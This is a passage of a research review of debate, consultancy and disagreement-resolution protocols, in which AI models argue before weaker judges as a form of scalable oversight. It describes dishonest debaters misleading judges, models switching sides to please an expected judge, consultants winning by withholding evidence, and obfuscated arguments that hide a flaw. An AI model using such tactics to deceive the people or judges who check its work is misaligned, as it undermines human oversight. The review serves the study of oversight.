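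In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. These mistakes fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts for the larger Qwen pairing, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Claude. Rejections of correct solutions changed by less than three percentage points. If the verdicts will be used to train a model, reducing wrong acceptances is more useful than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong solution rewards bad work, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

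The size of the gain depended on the judge's instructions, which originally told it to treat the proposer's defense as biased and to trace through an example. When the researchers removed these and similar instructions for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge did better in consultancy and about the same in debate, so the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. They consider 7.3 the more reliable estimate.

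They also replaced this pairing's judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that was debating. The gain fell to 3.3 points with the original instructions and to a statistically insignificant 1.9 with the simpler ones. Debate's macro-F1 stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, while consultancy's rose from 0.69 to as high as 0.82. The critic added less because the new judge could already find most of the errors without it.

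In an earlier trial by the same team, using a set of programming tasks called BigCodeBench, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers blamed the benchmark, and an automated review flagged problems such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests in 57% of its tasks. Some of the solutions marked wrong may have been reasonable, in which case the judges were right to accept them. The team repaired the benchmark but used other tasks for the main experiments.

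### What the critic and the judge each have to do

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the criticism.

The critics in the two unsuccessful pairings had no real advantage over the judge. The gpt-oss critic's macro-F1 was slightly below what its judge scored by reading the solution alone, and the smaller Qwen critic's was 0.7 points above its judge's. In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and with its help the judge came within three points of the critic's score.

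The researchers had Claude Opus read the reasoning behind a selection of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, judges had done so in at least 91% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person checked Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the fall for gpt-oss is too large for minor labelling errors to explain.

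In one programming task, a critic helped the judge reject a faulty program. Given two numbers, n and s, the program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when every other node is attached directly to the root. The proposer's program rejected an input only if s was less than n or too large, so it would try to build a three-node tree with a total of 3, even though the minimum is 5. Without the critic, the judge ran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out again, tested n = 3 and s = 3, and rejected the program.

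In another task, a program printed 4 when n was 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic identified this case but misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss judge responded with a table in which it wrongly claimed that the program had a special rule for n = 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. With only five pairings, some other weakness of those models could also be responsible. The test with a stronger judge does support the idea that the critic's advantage over the judge matters, because the gain shrank when the judge was as capable as the critic.

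These critics also had no reason to lie. The experiment measures the value of a competent second opinion, which may be greater than that of an opponent who has to attack the solution even when it is correct.

### Leaving out the later speeches

Elasky and colleagues also tested judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message. In the three successful pairings, the judge's verdict matched its verdict after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not change significantly.

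The smallest Qwen judge changed its verdicts more often. After reading the later speeches, it switched from rejecting to accepting 104 solutions and from accepting to rejecting 28. Its error rate changed by only 0.2 points because the corrections and new mistakes nearly cancelled out.

The critic's first message already responds to the proposer's solution, so the experiment shows that further exchanges were unnecessary, but not that the critic would have been as useful without reading the solution. Adding a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first one, had no significant effect on the larger Qwen pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points on the smaller one. For the larger pairing, then, a second model helped when it examined the first model's work but not when it did the task again.

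This fits the earlier hidden-text results. Khan and colleagues tested extra rounds, Parrish and colleagues tested counter-arguments, and neither addition improved accuracy.

### Rebuttal as a deterrent

Rebuttal might still matter by discouraging false claims. Suppose a false claim raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 points if it goes unanswered and lowers it by 30 points if the opponent refutes it. If the opponent refutes such claims more than 40% of the time, making them doesn't pay. (The numbers are made up.)

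A debater who learns that an opponent will rebut false claims will stop making the ones that are easy to refute. The rebuttals in the finished debates will then contain few corrections, and deleting them won't make the judge less accurate. But if the debaters had trained without expecting a rebuttal, their opening speeches might have contained more falsehoods. An experimenter who only deletes speeches from finished transcripts can't detect this effect of training.

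Detecting deterrence requires training some debaters who face rebuttals and others who don't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did this in its one-turn experiment. Judges were as accurate with the one-turn debaters, who never faced a rebuttal in training, as with the two-turn debaters. This is only weak evidence against deterrence. If Llama 3 8B rarely produced a convincing rebuttal, training against its rebuttals would have had little deterrent effect. The one-turn debaters may also have avoided unsupported claims because the judge would see those claims next to the opponent's quotations.

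The models in the proposer-critic experiment were not trained to debate, so they had no chance to learn from being refuted. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) offers two readings of the result. The pessimistic one is that rebuttals are useless, and developers should just train critics to give one good message. The optimistic one is that current models don't know how to use the later rounds, but training could teach them.

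People can anticipate a rebuttal without special training. Michael and colleagues suggested that this helped their human debates, but they did not test debates in which nobody could reply.

### Letting the models resolve their disagreement

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two models that disagreed to work out together which answer was right, rather than argue to win. Every turn, each model reads the other's last argument and looks for the crux, which is the premise, step or sub-question behind their disagreement. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The models stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the exchange and answers.

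The researchers took expert-level multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks and kept 620 on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In the debates, each model had to stick to its original answer. The table gives average accuracy:

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
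| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| The stronger model in the pair, with no judge | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, benchmark and pair. But debate was no more accurate here than tossing a coin between the two answers, one of which was always right.

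Double consultancy beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations, which is another sign that exchanging arguments doesn't necessarily help a judge. But the judge's instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rebuttal.

The judge had almost no role in resolving disagreements. The models reached agreement on about 98% of the questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy was therefore essentially how often the models agreed on the correct answer.

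This helps explain why disagreement resolution's advantage over debate depended on the judge's strength. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge for the first pair and ranked the judges on each benchmark by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points better than debate for the weakest judges, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger groups. A stronger judge can make better use of a debate, but its strength doesn't help when it accepts whatever the models agree on.

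Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than disagreement resolution. The judge doesn't know which model is stronger, though, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a subset in which each model was right about half the time, and trusting either one alone would have given about 50%. Disagreement resolution averaged about 59% on this subset, so its discussions tended to move the models toward the truth. Debate averaged about 42%.

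Models differed in how well they gave up wrong answers while keeping right ones. The published figures on how often models changed their answers imply that GPT-4o gave up its answer about equally often whether it was right (about 86% of turns) or wrong (87%). Kimi K2 Thinking gave up right answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48% of the time, which is consistent with its pair doing better.

The protocol assumes that both models are trying to find the truth. Jiang and colleagues state this assumption and argue that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. But in a debate the honest model keeps arguing for the correct answer to the end, whereas in disagreement resolution a dishonest model that never concedes could persuade a partner like GPT-4o to abandon it. The judge would then see two experts agreeing on a false answer.

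## What happens to accuracy as advocates become more persuasive

Researchers want debate and consultancy to work on models more capable than today's. They can't test those models yet, but they can make today's advocates more or less persuasive and measure whether judge accuracy rises or falls. If accuracy rises with persuasiveness, the protocol may keep working as models improve. If it falls, the protocol gets worse as people come to need it.

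Persuasiveness also matters because training would reward it. A developer can reward advocates for winning without knowing which answers are correct, but has to hope that verdicts become more accurate as advocates win more often.

### Two ways to strengthen an advocate

Khan and colleagues strengthened most of their advocates without training them. One of their methods was best-of-N sampling, the general form of the best-of-16 sampling described earlier. For a debater defending answer A, it works like this:

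1. The debater writes N drafts of its speech, with extra randomness so that the drafts differ.
2. A program checks the quotations in each draft.
3. A second model, called the preference model, sees a draft next to the placeholder speech for the opponent and replies with one letter, A or B.
4. The draft's score is the logarithm of the probability that the preference model gives to A. The draft with the highest score goes into the debate.

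In a printed example, the question is how a narrator regards a man who claims to be an alien. One draft scored −0.00015 and another −0.048, which correspond to probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both are close to certainty because the placeholder contains no evidence for the other side.

In critique-and-refinement, a critic that has read the story writes several critiques of the debater's draft, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its speech. This method can be combined with best-of-N. A debater that writes four drafts, gets eight critiques and writes four revisions uses 16 model calls, the same as best-of-16. For the same number of calls, best-of-N alone produced more persuasive debaters.

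Critique-and-refinement also led to more concessions. Critics sometimes asked dishonest debaters for evidence that didn't exist, and the debaters conceded. Because concessions inflate judge accuracy, the experimenters reworked the instructions to prevent them. They also rejected revisions that mentioned a critique, because dishonest debaters mentioned one more often and the judge might have noticed the pattern.

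### From wins to ratings

Elo ratings turn the results of many matches into one number per debater. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

For example, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 beat Claude 2.1 with a single draft 59.9% of the time when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Solving for the difference in ratings gives:

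E₁ − E₂ = 400 × log₁₀(0.599/0.401) ≈ 70

Khan and colleagues set the single-draft version's rating to zero, so this match alone would give the best-of-4 version a rating of 70. Its published rating, which combines three model judges, is 79. The numbers differ because Khan and colleagues fit the ratings to all the matches at once, choosing those whose predicted win rates come closest to the actual ones.

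The experimenters also gave each debater separate ratings for defending correct and incorrect answers, as if it were two players. The difference between the two is the advantage of having the correct answer. When a model debates a copy of itself, this advantage determines how accurate the judge should be:

| Advantage of the correct side | Expected judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 100 points | 64% |
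| 200 points | 76% |
| 300 points | 85% |

If a model improves equally at defending correct and incorrect answers, the advantage stays the same and so does accuracy. More persuasive debaters therefore help the judge only if they improve more at defending correct ones.

### Twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They ran 40 of the 190 possible matches, in a tournament that paired debaters with similar records. Each match covered 291 questions, and the debaters argued each question twice, swapping answers the second time.

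Debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The experimenters then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy rose with the debater's rating. The new questions matter because a few odd tournament questions could otherwise have produced both the high ratings and the high accuracy.

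Accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were the judges. These weaker judges were less accurate throughout, and their ratings of the debaters were closer together.

Quotations may explain part of the trend. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations and longer ones, while weaker debaters more often invented or repeated quotations. Within each model, best-of-N sampling and critique-and-refinement both increased the number of genuine quotations. More persuasive debaters therefore often gave the judge more evidence.

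But the underlying model affected persuasiveness more than the sampling method did. The trend is partly a comparison of GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which differ in much more than how hard they try to persuade. The effect of extra sampling on a single model is easier to see in the direct matches, again with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge:

| Model | Best-of-16 against | Win rate of best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
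| GPT-3.5-Turbo | One draft | 77.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Best-of-4 | 55.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Best-of-8 | 54.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-4 | 53.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-8 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Best-of-32 | 50.5% |

Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving beyond best-of-16. They suspected that the best-of-32 drafts were too random, because they had raised the randomness again for that version. The direct matches suggest that improvement had nearly stopped by best-of-8. Each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the last three rows are all consistent with no improvement.

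The best GPT-4-Turbo debaters differ so little in skill that the experiment can't show much about what happens to accuracy at the top of the range. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* similarly calls the relationship between skill and accuracy ambiguous for the GPT-4-level debaters.

### How much of the consultancy slope is arithmetic

In consultancy, accuracy fell as N rose. Khan and colleagues also compared a larger set of consultants, including some that used critique-and-refinement, and found that the judge was less accurate with consultants that won more often.

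Some of this decline follows from how the two scores work. If h is again the share of honest consultants the judge believes, combining the earlier formulas gives:

judge accuracy = ½ + h − win rate

If h stays the same, each percentage point added to the win rate lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The GPT-4-Turbo judge already believed nearly all the strongest consultants, so h could not rise much. The accuracy ceiling described earlier has the same cause.

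Suppose the judge believes 95% of honest consultants and 75% of dishonest ones. Now give both the same boost, one that doubles the odds of winning and is worth about 120 Elo points. (The numbers are made up.)

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest consultants believed | 95% | 97.4% |
| Dishonest consultants believed | 75% | 85.7% |
| Win rate | 85% | 91.6% |
| Judge accuracy | 60% | 55.9% |

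Dishonest consultants gain about 11 points and honest ones about 2, even though both get the same boost. In a debate between copies of one model, both sides would get the same boost and accuracy wouldn't change.

Khan and colleagues explained the decline differently. Honesty training had already made their models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so selecting among drafts might help dishonest consultants more, by letting them try out deceptive approaches. The debates offer some support for this, since the preference model's scores varied more between a dishonest debater's drafts than between an honest one's. But if selection mainly improved lying, debates should also have become less accurate, and they became more accurate. The arithmetic can account for the decline in consultancy and is consistent with the debate results.

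The decline is still a problem. A judge could have avoided it by becoming more skeptical as consultants improved, but GPT-4-Turbo didn't. The slope describes how that judge reacts to better consultants, and it might be different for a less agreeable judge.

The experimenters fitted a line to these results and to one point they didn't observe, at a win rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%. That point is correct by definition, but a point at the far end of a graph can strongly affect the slope of a fitted line. The line's slope toward 50% is therefore not evidence that real consultants would get there. The fall in accuracy with larger N doesn't depend on this line.

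### Where the debate trend weakens

In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the drafts and judged the debates. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base to select the drafts and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy was lower and less strongly related to debater skill. Some of the benefit of best-of-N sampling may therefore come from choosing arguments that suit a particular judge.

GPT-4-Base was also a poor selector, with a strong bias toward one answer position. And the experimenters reused the debaters' original ratings, although changing the selector could have changed how persuasive the debaters were. The result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the trend disappears when the selector and judge differ. The upward trends with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges are evidence against that, since GPT-4-Turbo selected the drafts there too.

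In a smaller test, human judges gave 519 verdicts on 32 questions, in both debates and consultancies. The test used two of the weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). The GPT-4-Turbo debater from the main human experiment was rated 141.

People were less accurate with either of the weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the trend predicts. But they were about equally accurate with the two weaker ones, even though those were 139 points apart and the stronger of them, Claude 2.1, was only 62 points below GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and model judges probably find different things persuasive. Because the test had only three debaters and used different sets of questions, it gives only rough support for the idea that better debaters help people.

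Kenton and colleagues looked for the same trend on their eight text-only tasks. They compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. The debaters gave only opening speeches, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the main judge.

All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. On hidden-text tasks, this advantage grew slightly with the debater's rating, and judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters. On visible problems, the advantage did not clearly grow, and both the ratings and the judge's accuracy varied less. The ratings came from 512 sampled debates, or 64 per task, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on any one task.

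Best-of-4 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly improving accuracy. A mismatch between selector and judge can't explain this, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was both. But the selector compared the drafts with one another, whereas the earlier study's selector compared them with a placeholder opponent. Kenton and colleagues called the result a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because researchers use best-of-N sampling as a substitute for training that takes less compute.

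The debaters' ratings may also reflect the judges' biases about style, so a higher rating may not mean that a debater argues better. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because they were biased toward the style of their own model family.

### Training debaters to win

Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* was the first test of actual training. It used reinforcement learning to train Claude for one-turn debates about the QuALITY stories, with models as judges. Kenton and colleagues later called the results promising, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the training did not significantly increase judge accuracy. Both can be right if debate helped the judge but further training of the debaters added little.

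The self-play study did find a gain. Its debaters began as a small Llama model that had learned from earlier debate transcripts. They then improved by direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to produce the better of two responses. The experimenters obtained the pairs like this:

1. The debater in training writes two opening speeches, and the opponent writes one.
2. After each of its openings, the debater writes two second speeches, which makes four complete debates.
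3. The judge reads each debate and gives a probability that the debater's answer is correct.
4. A second speech gets the probability from its own debate. An opening gets the average of the two debates it appears in.

As a made-up example, suppose the judge gives the debater 70% and 50% in the two debates that start with the first opening, and 60% and 40% in the two that start with the second. The openings' average scores are then 60% and 50%, so the model learns to prefer the first. Each set of four debates provides one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches. Three pairs for each side of 1,252 questions gives 7,512 pairs, and the experimenters collected this many twice.

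The debaters learned only what persuaded the judge, not which answers were correct. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model trained on human verdicts, about 10% of which were wrong.

Training raised the debater's win rate against the other versions from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy increased by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). The increase in accuracy was statistically significant on both easy and hard questions.

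Accuracy rose much less than persuasiveness. The rise in win rate from 31% to 67% corresponds to about 262 Elo points, which predicts that the final debater would beat the first about 82% of the time; it actually won 82.5%. Accuracy averaged 77% over all versions. If it rose from 75% to 79%, the honest side's advantage would have grown from about 191 Elo points to 230. Under this assumption, the debater improved by 262 points overall, but by only about 40 points more when defending correct answers than when defending incorrect ones.

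Consultants' persuasiveness had no apparent relationship to accuracy. The first consultant won 36% of the time. The paper gives the final consultant's win rate as 50% in one place and 52% in another, a difference too small to matter on 433 questions.

This doesn't contradict the decline in the earlier experiments, where the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so accuracy could hardly avoid falling. Here, training raised the consultants' win rate only from 36% to 50%, and accuracy doesn't have to fall in that range. If training had raised the odds of winning equally for honest and dishonest consultants, accuracy would have gone from 68% to about 70%, a change small enough to miss. If the consultants had gone on to win 80% or 90% of the time, accuracy could hardly have avoided falling here too.

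### What the trained advocates learned

The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the first debater. The final consultant quoted 70% fewer than the first consultant, though this was barely statistically significant because the amounts varied so much. The consultant also became repetitive, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech came from its first.

Competition may explain the difference. An unsupported claim looks weak beside an opponent's quotation, so a debater that doesn't quote will lose. A consultant can leave out the evidence because it has no opponent to show the judge a better-supported case.

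The experimenters also checked whether the advocates had learned to persuade judges in general or only the judge used to train them. They had GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge, evaluate the same versions of the advocates. The correlation between the two judges' win rates was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

So the debaters' new skills worked on both judges, while some of what the consultants learned worked mainly on the first. The gap between the correlations may exaggerate this difference. The consultants' win rates covered a narrower range, so random variation would lower their correlation more. An untrained judge may also agree with most consultants whatever they say, which would hide differences between them.

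### What best-of-N sampling can miss

Best-of-N sampling can only choose from speeches that a model already writes. If a very effective deceptive tactic appears in one speech out of 1,000, a batch of 16 drafts will include it only about 1.6% of the time. Training, by contrast, can make a rare tactic common once the model has won a few debates with it.

The sampling method used by Khan and colleagues also picks one speech at a time, on the assumption that the opponent will reply with an empty assertion. It can't reward an opening claim meant to trap the opponent in the third round, for instance, whereas the self-play training rewarded each opening according to how the whole debate ended.

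A trend found with best-of-N sampling may not continue under heavier training. Kenton and colleagues add that the theoretical case for debate applies only to debaters that have finished learning to win. The self-play study comes closer to testing such debaters, but it used one small model on one kind of task, and its debaters were probably still far from the best possible strategy.

### Whether the models lie badly

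Honesty training alone could produce the debate trend. If a stronger model is better at defending what it believes but is still reluctant to lie, its advantage when defending the correct answer will grow. A model without that reluctance might improve equally at defending correct and incorrect answers. Kenton and colleagues want to repeat their tests with models trained to be helpful but not specifically honest, and Khan and colleagues expected such models to debate better on tasks where theirs kept conceding.

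In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked at belief separately from truth. They put 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. To find out what a model believed, they asked each question five times, took the most common answer, and then asked again in different words. They dropped every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

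The models then debated one another on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the experiment measured persuasiveness rather than accuracy. When defending their own beliefs, all four models had higher Elo ratings in debate and were more persuasive as consultants.

Despite this result, the speeches suggest that models can argue well against their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, without telling GPT-5 which was which. GPT-5 judged the arguments against the model's belief to be clearer and more relevant, and they tended to contain more evidence and examples.

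The judge's own opinions could explain why the better-rated arguments lost. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. If the judge usually shared the debaters' beliefs, debaters would win more often when defending those beliefs, even if they could argue the other side just as well. Carro and colleagues agree that the judge's beliefs probably played a large part. A better test would use questions on which the judge and the debaters disagree.

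The models were also willing to argue against their beliefs. Before some of the debates and consultancies, the experimenters described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief and let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the side they expected this judge to favor, though the actual judge had instructions to be objective. They rarely switched when they had no description of the judge.

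The self-play study offers a different way to separate belief from truth. Its hard questions were those on which the initial debater had chosen to defend the incorrect answer, yet judges who saw debates on them were still right 65.7% of the time. One choice by a small model is weak evidence of what it believes. But the result suggests that correct answers have an advantage that doesn't depend on the debater's honesty, presumably because the story contains better quotations for them. Visible problems have no hidden text to quote, which may partly explain why Kenton and colleagues found a weaker trend there.

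## How a dishonest debater beats an honest one

Judges still chose the wrong answer in about 16% of Michael and colleagues' human debates and in 12% of Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debates. Both teams reread the lost debates and labelled the causes. One mistake could have several labels, and the table leaves out a few rare ones.

| Who or what was at fault | Cause | Michael and colleagues (24 mistakes) | Khan and colleagues (about 57 mistakes) |
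|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater | Used evidence badly | 46% | 67% |
| Honest debater | Did not answer the opponent | 21% | 26% |
| Honest debater | Said something false and got caught | 8% | No such label |
| Judge | Missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge | Relied on a false intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Judge | Stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |
| Judge | Misread the question | 17% | No such label |
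| Judge | Stopped right after changing sides | 8% | Not possible |
| Question | Correct answer hard to show by quotation | No such label | 26% |
| Question | Correct answer only implicit | 4% | 14% |
| Question | False premise or wrong official answer | 13% | No such label |

In both studies, honest debaters lost most often because of the evidence they chose. Khan and colleagues often found that the honest model hadn't quoted a line in the story that proved the correct answer or disproved the opponent's claim, so many dishonest debaters won without doing anything clever.

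Attempts to improve model debaters have had mixed results. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on human debates, which made it more persuasive but still weaker than Claude 2.0. Showing Claude 2.1 eight sample debates helped slightly, but showing it 32 made it worse. These tests measured persuasiveness, so they don't show whether the honest side chose better quotations.

Debaters also tend not to answer each other's arguments. On a five-point scale, judges gave human debaters an average of 2.5 for how well they answered their opponents, and GPT-4 only 1.6. Khan and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged more conflict, but accuracy stayed within the range of their other trials.

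### The shooting in *Stalemate in Space*

One debate that Michael and colleagues printed shows how several of these errors can combine. In the story *Stalemate in Space*, a woman named Evelyn poses as a dancer to infiltrate the compound of Perat, an official who can probe minds. The question is what their relationship is like. The correct answer is that Perat trusts Evelyn because she has fooled him, and the wrong answer is that he manipulates her because he has probed her true consciousness.

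The honest debater opened with a passage in which Perat has "accepted her at her own face value" because of her false memories. This passage nearly settles the question, but the judge doubted that accepting someone meant trusting them and gave the correct answer a 35% probability.

The dishonest debater then brought up a scene in which Evelyn shoots her father, and argued that Perat must have manipulated her into it. The honest debater could have admitted the shooting and disputed the inference, since a spy might shoot someone to protect her cover. Instead, the honest debater claimed that a different woman had fired.

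At first this did no harm. The judge found the opening quotation clearer with more context and moved to 75% for the correct answer. But the debaters spent the next two rounds arguing about who had been on the balcony where the shooting took place. The dishonest debater quoted Perat's invitation to Evelyn to join him there, and the honest debater had no quotation that put another woman on it. The judge fell to 33% and then to 1%, for a score of:

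log₂(0.01) − 0.05 × 4 = −6.64 − 0.20 = −6.84

The average for human debates was −0.89. The dishonest debater was right about who fired the gun, but that doesn't show whether Perat had realized Evelyn's memories were false.

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a judge should rule against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters make mistakes and judges can't always tell whether someone has lied. Their judges mostly followed it anyway. The rule is safe only if honest debaters rarely get caught saying false things. Suppose judges catch dishonest debaters 30% of the time and honest ones 5% of the time. If only one debater gets caught, the chance that it is the dishonest one is about 89%, so the judge in this debate should not have gone to 99% on the lie alone. (The rates are made up.)

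A strict rule also gives dishonest debaters a reason to accuse their opponents of lying. Michael and colleagues report that this sometimes worked.

### Judges who stop too soon

*The Avenger* opens with a superhuman named Robert killing Peter, a scientist, and then goes back to explain what led to the killing. The question is what the reader eventually understands about that scene. The correct answer is that Robert is logical but torn by emotion, and the wrong one is that he is now governed completely by cold logic.

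The honest debater quoted a passage about a tear running down Robert's cheek, while the dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself a being of logic who doesn't comprehend fear or love. The judge then ended the debate and assigned 70% probability to the wrong answer. With another speech, the honest debater could have pointed out that Robert says the line about logic in the flashback, before the killing, so it can't show how he feels afterwards. Another round would have carried a penalty of 0.05 points, and the judge's verdict scored −1.79.

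In eight of the 24 mistakes, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues propose requiring another round in both situations, which seems sensible for human judges, but nobody has tested it separately. The labels cover only debates that judges got wrong, so they don't show how often judges stopped after one round and were right. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the length at three rounds, although their model judges did best after one or two.

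Inattentive judging is harder to fix with a rule. Some people seem to judge better than others. The two best judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right in all 36 of their human debates, though luck may have helped. Someone with the average accuracy of 84% would get 18 debates in a row right about 4% of the time, and the study had 19 participants.

Khan and colleagues found that showing GPT-4-Turbo a few judged debates raised its accuracy as a judge by about six points. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo to imitate people's written reasoning lowered its accuracy. The best-supported remedy is pooling several people's verdicts, which raised accuracy in debate to at least 95%. It isn't clear whether pooling works by cancelling out the judges' mistakes or the honest debaters' mistakes.

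### Questions that quotations can't settle

Sometimes neither debater has a correct answer to defend. In a story called *Rx*, two doctors practise medicine and surgery, but a question about their specialties offered only "blood, brain" and "unknown". The debater for "blood, brain", who was labelled dishonest, began by correctly telling the judge that both answers were wrong and quoting the line about medicine and surgery. The opponent, who was labelled honest, falsely claimed that the doctors had no specialties. The judge chose "unknown" with 60% confidence, and this counted as correct.

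Experimenters can discard ambiguous questions. Khan and colleagues kept only those whose answers every careful reader had found unambiguous. This doesn't help when the answer is clear to someone who has read the whole story but isn't stated in any short passage. That problem contributed to about a quarter of the mistakes in their debates.

A deployed system can't discard its users' unclear questions. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters might first ask the judge what such a question means. But a dishonest debater could use that conversation to talk the judge into a misleading interpretation.

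### What more skill would change

If honest debaters stopped misusing evidence, and every judge whose mistake was partly due to that misuse chose correctly instead, accuracy would rise from 84% to about 92% in the study by Michael and colleagues and from 88% to about 96% in the study by Khan and colleagues. These are upper limits, since many of the mistakes also had other causes.

They also assume that dishonest debaters don't improve. More skill should help honest debaters find the right quotation and answer the opponent, but it should also help dishonest debaters find the judge's false intuitions, or a side issue on which they happen to be right, like the shooting. The experiments on persuasiveness suggest that the honest side gains more when there is a story to quote, but they give less reason to expect this on visible problems.

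The human liars may have missed strategies that would have beaten the honest debaters. Michael and colleagues add that some may have given up too easily, and one of the debates they printed as a random sample includes an example. The debate was over a question about an alien people called the Uxen, and the dishonest debater's entire second speech was "judge have you considered voting for me because it would make me happy".

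The error table can't show when a dishonest debater missed a winning strategy. A researcher can search the story for good quotations that an honest debater missed, but would have to invent the dishonest debater's missed strategy and guess whether the judge would have fallen for it. The 84% accuracy may therefore be higher than it would be against better liars.

As a remedy, they propose training debaters against each other long enough for the strongest lies to appear and for honest debaters to learn to counter them. They advise against using only models already trained to be honest, because honest debaters would then never practise against the best lies. The self-play experiment with Llama 3 8B was a small step in this direction.

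### Taking away the quotations

Verified quotations limit what a dishonest debater can invent. In the test by Khan and colleagues described earlier, the model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with commentary alone.

Having an opponent can't compensate for a lack of quotations. If the debaters arguing about *Stalemate in Space* had been free to invent lines, either could have described a balcony with any number of women on it. The other could only have denied it, leaving the judge with two unsupported statements.

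Khan and colleagues kept commentary because it makes debates easier for people to read and is closer to how people use language models, though these results might suggest banning it. They did not test quotation-only debates on people, but 13 of the 16 judges who answered their survey said they relied mostly on the quotations.

Other subjects need other kinds of evidence. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics, and Michael and colleagues suggest running the code in debates about programs. Neither team tested its suggestions.

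### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions that were simple to state but had counterintuitive answers. The debaters had no text to quote. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false conclusion from steps that each looked plausible. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, so some step had to be wrong, but neither could say which. The researchers called these obfuscated arguments.

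A similar problem can arise in arithmetic. A quick test can show that a 617-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors, and finding them may be beyond any existing computer. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can argue:

1. It has no factor between 2 and X.
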